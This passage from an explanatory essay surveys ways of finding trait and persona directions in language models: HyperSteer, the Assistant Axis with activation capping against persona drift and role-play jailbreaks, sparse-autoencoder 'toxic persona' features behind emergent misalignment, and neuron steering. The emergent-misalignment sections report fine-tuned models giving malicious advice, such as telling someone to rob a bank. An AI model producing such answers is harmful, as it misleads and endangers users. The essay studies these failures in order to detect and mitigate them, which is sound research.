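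| Persona-vector pipeline | A trait description | The description |
| Network that turns text into vectors | A description, plus thousands of others for training | The description |
| Principal components of role vectors | A list of roles | People who look at the roles at each end |
| Sparse autoencoder features | A large body of text, and often a behaviour to explain | People or models who read the texts that activate a feature |
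| Single neurons | A question | A model that reads the answers |

### From a sentence straight to a vector

The most direct way to turn a description into a vector skips the contrasting answers. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork, a network whose output becomes part of another network. Their hypernetwork is a copy of the target model without its last few layers. It processes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and a small extra network converts its final activation into a steering vector for the target.

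The hypernetwork's training data paired each of about 16,000 instructions with 72 ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers that followed both the instruction and the request, which made more than a million examples. Training adjusted the hypernetwork, but not the target model's weights, until the steered target gave those answers a higher probability. The trained hypernetwork can then produce a vector from a new instruction in one pass, with no data to collect, filter or average.

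The simplest version processes only the instruction and always gives the same vector for it, much like a persona vector. The best version also uses the target's activations on the current request, so its vector changes with each request. That helps with steering, but it leaves no single direction for a developer to monitor.

GPT-4o-mini gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for following the instruction, answering the request and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

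| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen instructions | Gemma-2-2B, new instructions | Gemma-2-9B, seen instructions | Gemma-2-9B, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

Even the simplest version of HyperSteer scored about twice as high on instructions it had never processed as subtraction did on instructions for which it had examples. But an ordinary prompt scored higher than every version on new instructions. The comparison may also be biased toward HyperSteer, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote its training answers and scored the results. Sun and colleagues raise the possibility that the judge gives higher scores to text like its own.

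The instructions come from labels for sparse autoencoder features, such as references to Java interfaces, legal terminology and mathematical symbols. These have little to do with character, so the scores don't measure how well HyperSteer would generate a vector for evil.

HyperSteer takes a lot of compute to set up, since its largest hypernetwork for Gemma-2-2B has about as many parameters as Gemma itself. According to the curve that Sun and colleagues fitted to their training compute, the compute per concept drops below that of the best trained-vector method at around 300 concepts, and eventually to about 13% of it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later compared 23 methods on the same two models. It found that no activation-steering method, including HyperSteer, expressed a concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage to other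 things, such as fluency, knowledge or safety.

HyperSteer removes the need for contrast data for each new trait. But someone still has to write the sentence describing the trait, and so supplies the concept at the same point as before.

### An axis that nobody specified

Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out how their role vectors differ from one another overall. If $r_i$ is the vector for role $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all roles, the first component, or direction of greatest spread, is

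$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_i \bigl[(r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot u\bigr]^2.$$

The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

In a residual stream of two numbers, four roles might have the values ghost (1, 1), pirate (1, 3), reviewer (7, 1) and consultant (7, 3). The average is (4, 2). Each role differs from it by 3 on the first number and by 1 on the second, so the squared differences add up to 36 and 4. The first principal component is therefore (1, 0), and it accounts for 90% of the variation. It puts the reviewer and the consultant together at one end, although the calculation used no information about which roles are alike. If those two roles are removed, the first component becomes (0, 1), because the ghost and the pirate have the same first number, and the calculation no longer finds the original direction.

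In the real models, between 4 and 19 components were enough to cover 70% of the variation. The first component was nearly the same in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers measured how closely each role vector aligned with it in each model, and these measurements had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. The first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models agreed less on later components. Qwen and Llama largely shared a second component (0.89), but Gemma's was different, and Gemma's third component was almost at right angles to the other two models'.

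They then checked where each model's default, uninstructed persona fell on each component. It was within 3% of one end of the range on the first component, but at least 27% from either end on each of the next nine. They concluded that the first component measures distance from the default assistant, and called it the Assistant Axis.

Nobody had specified this axis, but the researchers and Claude had chosen the roles. The data may also have made this result likely. Partial performances, in which the model still called itself an AI, had their own vectors, so the data already contained a large gap in "assistant-ness". But the researchers found a similar axis when they used 240 traits instead of roles, with "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

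For practical work, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the fully performed roles from the average activation of the default assistant. The resulting vector had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer. They recommend this version because the first component might represent something else in another model. They therefore used the search to choose the contrast, then computed the vector by the usual subtraction.

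The axis is mainly used against persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like its usual self. The researchers had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Readings on the axis stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Readings on one turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next at 0.39 to 0.52. The published range is unsigned, but harm was more common further from the assistant end, so a low reading is a warning sign. It doesn't measure malice, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

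To stop the drift, they cap it. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest reading they allow, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

With $\tau = 3$, a state that measures 1 along $v$ gets $2v$ added to it, and a state that measures 4 is unchanged. Applying this rule across several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers used those same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the figure is probably a little high.

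### Features first, names afterwards

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of roles. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ from a model's activations on ordinary text, so that it can rebuild any activation from just a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and most of the amounts $a_i$ are zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few directions, and no trait name plays any part in it. Each direction, along with its amount, is a feature.

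Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to explain a strange result. After further training on something narrow, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Someone who needs money quickly might hear that they should rob a bank. The researchers looked for the cause in four steps:

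1. They recorded the features on 44 test questions before and after the training, and ranked them by how much they had increased.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers, and confirmed that subtracting these made the retrained models behave better.
4. Only then did they look for names, by reading the texts on which each feature was most active, with help from OpenAI's o3.

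The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". Several of the others concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and descriptions of what not to do. Searching first has a clear advantage here, because someone writing a trait description for this behaviour would probably have mentioned malice and deception, but I doubt many would have thought of sarcasm.

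The features also lead to different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with "toxic persona" made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature caused factual errors. "Toxic persona" also gave early warning, as it had already become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the retrained model still scored zero on the test for malicious answers.

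This search still depended on a human concept, because Wang and colleagues started with a definition of misalignment, questions that bring it out and a model to grade the answers. They acknowledge that they were investigating a known and easily detected problem. They also repeated the first step using the training examples instead of the test questions, and the four most important features still ranked in the top 100. Someone would then have had to read through those 100 features and recognise which were worrying.

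Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers had not named these feature directions in advance. When they searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

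Sometimes a search finds a feature that has no obvious name. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared Gemma-3-4B as an assistant, as a role-player and as a storyteller. At the middle layer they studied, filtering cut 31,357 active features to 225. A judge model described the effect of steering with each, and the researchers labelled them by hand. One early-layer feature was active in only 4% of the assistant's answers, but in almost all the stories and almost all the answers given as a janitor, a robot or a dog. Subtracting it made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part. The researchers named the state that this feature and a related one help to produce "Immersive Simulation Mode". They could find the feature only because they had chosen to compare those three settings.

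The drawbacks are the compute needed to train an autoencoder and the work of interpreting it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the search with the naming, without supplying a list of traits, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the target model turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and a second copy turns the paragraph back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to contain the information needed to rebuild the activation.

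The text is in ordinary language only because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. Without that training, the first copy produced nonsense. The finished explanations recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but they can include false details. They can also be used to make steering vectors. The researchers edited an explanation so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions into activations, and subtracted one from the other. Steering with the difference worked about half the time.

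### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

A model contains hundreds of thousands of directions that nobody has to compute. Each layer has thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is. The *Neuron Persona Library*, released in October 2026, raised and then lowered the activation of each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B and asked the model, "Who are you?"

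They scaled each push to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did when steering. They started at 1.25 times that length and tried weaker pushes when the answer made no sense. Qwen normally replies that it is a language model developed by Alibaba. In 34,220 of the 884,736 answers, or about 4%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the answers, named the personas and rated their weirdness.

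The method needs no contrast data or extra training, and it covers every neuron. But the strongest pushes are longer than the residual stream, so they are weak evidence of what a neuron does in normal use. Under strong pushes, about a third of the answers change when the same prompt is batched with different prompts. A rerun of 580 clear personas reproduced 536 of them. No person has checked Haiku's labels. Pushing in random directions of the same length would show how much the choice of neuron matters.

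The question is about identity, so it also brings in a human concept. If a neuron made Qwen advise people to keep lost wallets but Qwen still introduced itself as Qwen, the library would record a normal answer.

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) sampled 30 answers to the same prompt, without asking about identity or any other trait. They applied principal component analysis to the average activations and kept the first two components. They then steered in both directions along each component and had a small Llama model describe the difference in one word.

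As a test, eight people named the aspects of style they would like to control for each prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched a requested aspect. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% did, apparently because the largest differences between its answers concerned formatting. This was slightly below the 38.4% achieved by analysing Qwen's text without its activations. In early trials, vectors from contrasting examples steered more strongly than the components did.

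A component passes this test only if it matches an idea that people already had. One that matches nothing counts as a failure, whether it is noise or a real distinction that none of the eight had considered. The one-word label has a similar effect, since the Llama model has to choose the nearest word even when none fits.

### Words that people don't have yet

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should expect this problem and invent new words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human equivalent. In their best example, researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

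Researchers can also use a new word to avoid reading too much into a familiar one. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", where M stands for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. Similarly, an evil vector might represent "evil$_M$", and researchers would have to find out how much that overlaps with what people mean by evil.

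One objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. They partly accept this, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses without the word "house". Another objection is that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve. They reply that superhuman systems are more likely to widen the gap. Geng and colleagues found that Qwen's trait relations closely match people's ratings, which suggests a large overlap for personality. But every trait they compared already had a human name, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a concept that people lack.

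They also propose making such words by adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When Gemma was asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, they got an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". Like the gambling vectors made from a model's own choices, the word began without a description, and people had to work out what it meant.

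A model can help put a learned trait into words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, using the word produced 92% of the change seen in the training examples. They then asked the model to describe each word and tested the description by using it in the prompt in place of the word. The longer descriptions produced 83% of the change.

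When a model names a direction, the label can pass a test of its effect on models and still mislead the people who read it. For a word that meant "single-sentence", Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym, which makes little sense to a person. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4.

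### A system that knows nothing about people

The following thought experiment, which is reasoning and not a finding, explores how much of this work depends on knowing about people. In it, a system has learned chemistry, statistics and programming from texts that never mention human life, so it doesn't know what an owner, a promise or an insult is. A researcher gives it full access to an ordinary language model and a one-sentence description of evil as a malicious wish to harm or manipulate people, then asks it to run the description-based pipeline.

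| Step | Could the system do it? |
|---|---|
| Write contrasting prompts and questions | No, except by copying words from the description |
| Record the target's activations | Yes |
| Judge how evil each answer is | No |
| Average and subtract | Yes |
| Choose a layer | Yes, if someone else supplies the scores |

A system with no concept of evil could still copy the word "evil" into a prompt, and the target model might play the part because it can interpret the word. Writing the questions would be harder, because the system couldn't distinguish a question about a lost wallet, which can reveal malice, from a multiplication problem, which can't. It also couldn't judge the answers. Keeping the cash and returning it are both physically possible, and the sentences describing them are equally grammatical, so neither criterion identifies the malicious answer. If people scored a thousand answers,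 the system could learn to predict their scores, but those people would then have supplied the concept.

Now suppose people supply the answers and the scores. Given the answers from the earlier worked example, the system correctly computes the vector (4, 3). The supplied scores are 12 without steering, 15 with steering at layer 10, 71 at layer 20 and 34 at layer 25, so the system chooses layer 20. If someone had swapped the words "evil" and "harmless" throughout the material, the system would have labelled the opposite vector "evil", and no calculation would have revealed the mistake.

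A search-first method suits it better. It could collect the target's answers to thousands of existing questions, find the main directions of variation, steer with each, and report what changes. Its report might look like this, with invented figures:

| Direction | Share of variation | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | Answers become 60% longer |
| 2 | 18% | More numbered lists |
| 3 | 6% | "Keep" replaces "return" in answers about a wallet, and cleaning advice more often combines bleach with acid |

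This information is useful, and the system could also report how the directions relate to one another and whether they recur in other models. It could use chemistry to explain that bleach and acid give off chlorine, but it couldn't explain why the target groups that advice with keeping a wallet. A person would notice direction 3 at once, but the system would have no reason to pick it out over direction 1, which accounts for far more of the variation.

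The system could get around this by prompting the target to describe direction 3. If the target produced the word "malice", the system could put that word in a prompt, check that the same changes appeared, and output a correctly labelled vector without understanding the label. The system would be relying on what the target had learned from human writing. If the target had learned only from the same science texts, it would lack that knowledge and would probably have no direction for malice.
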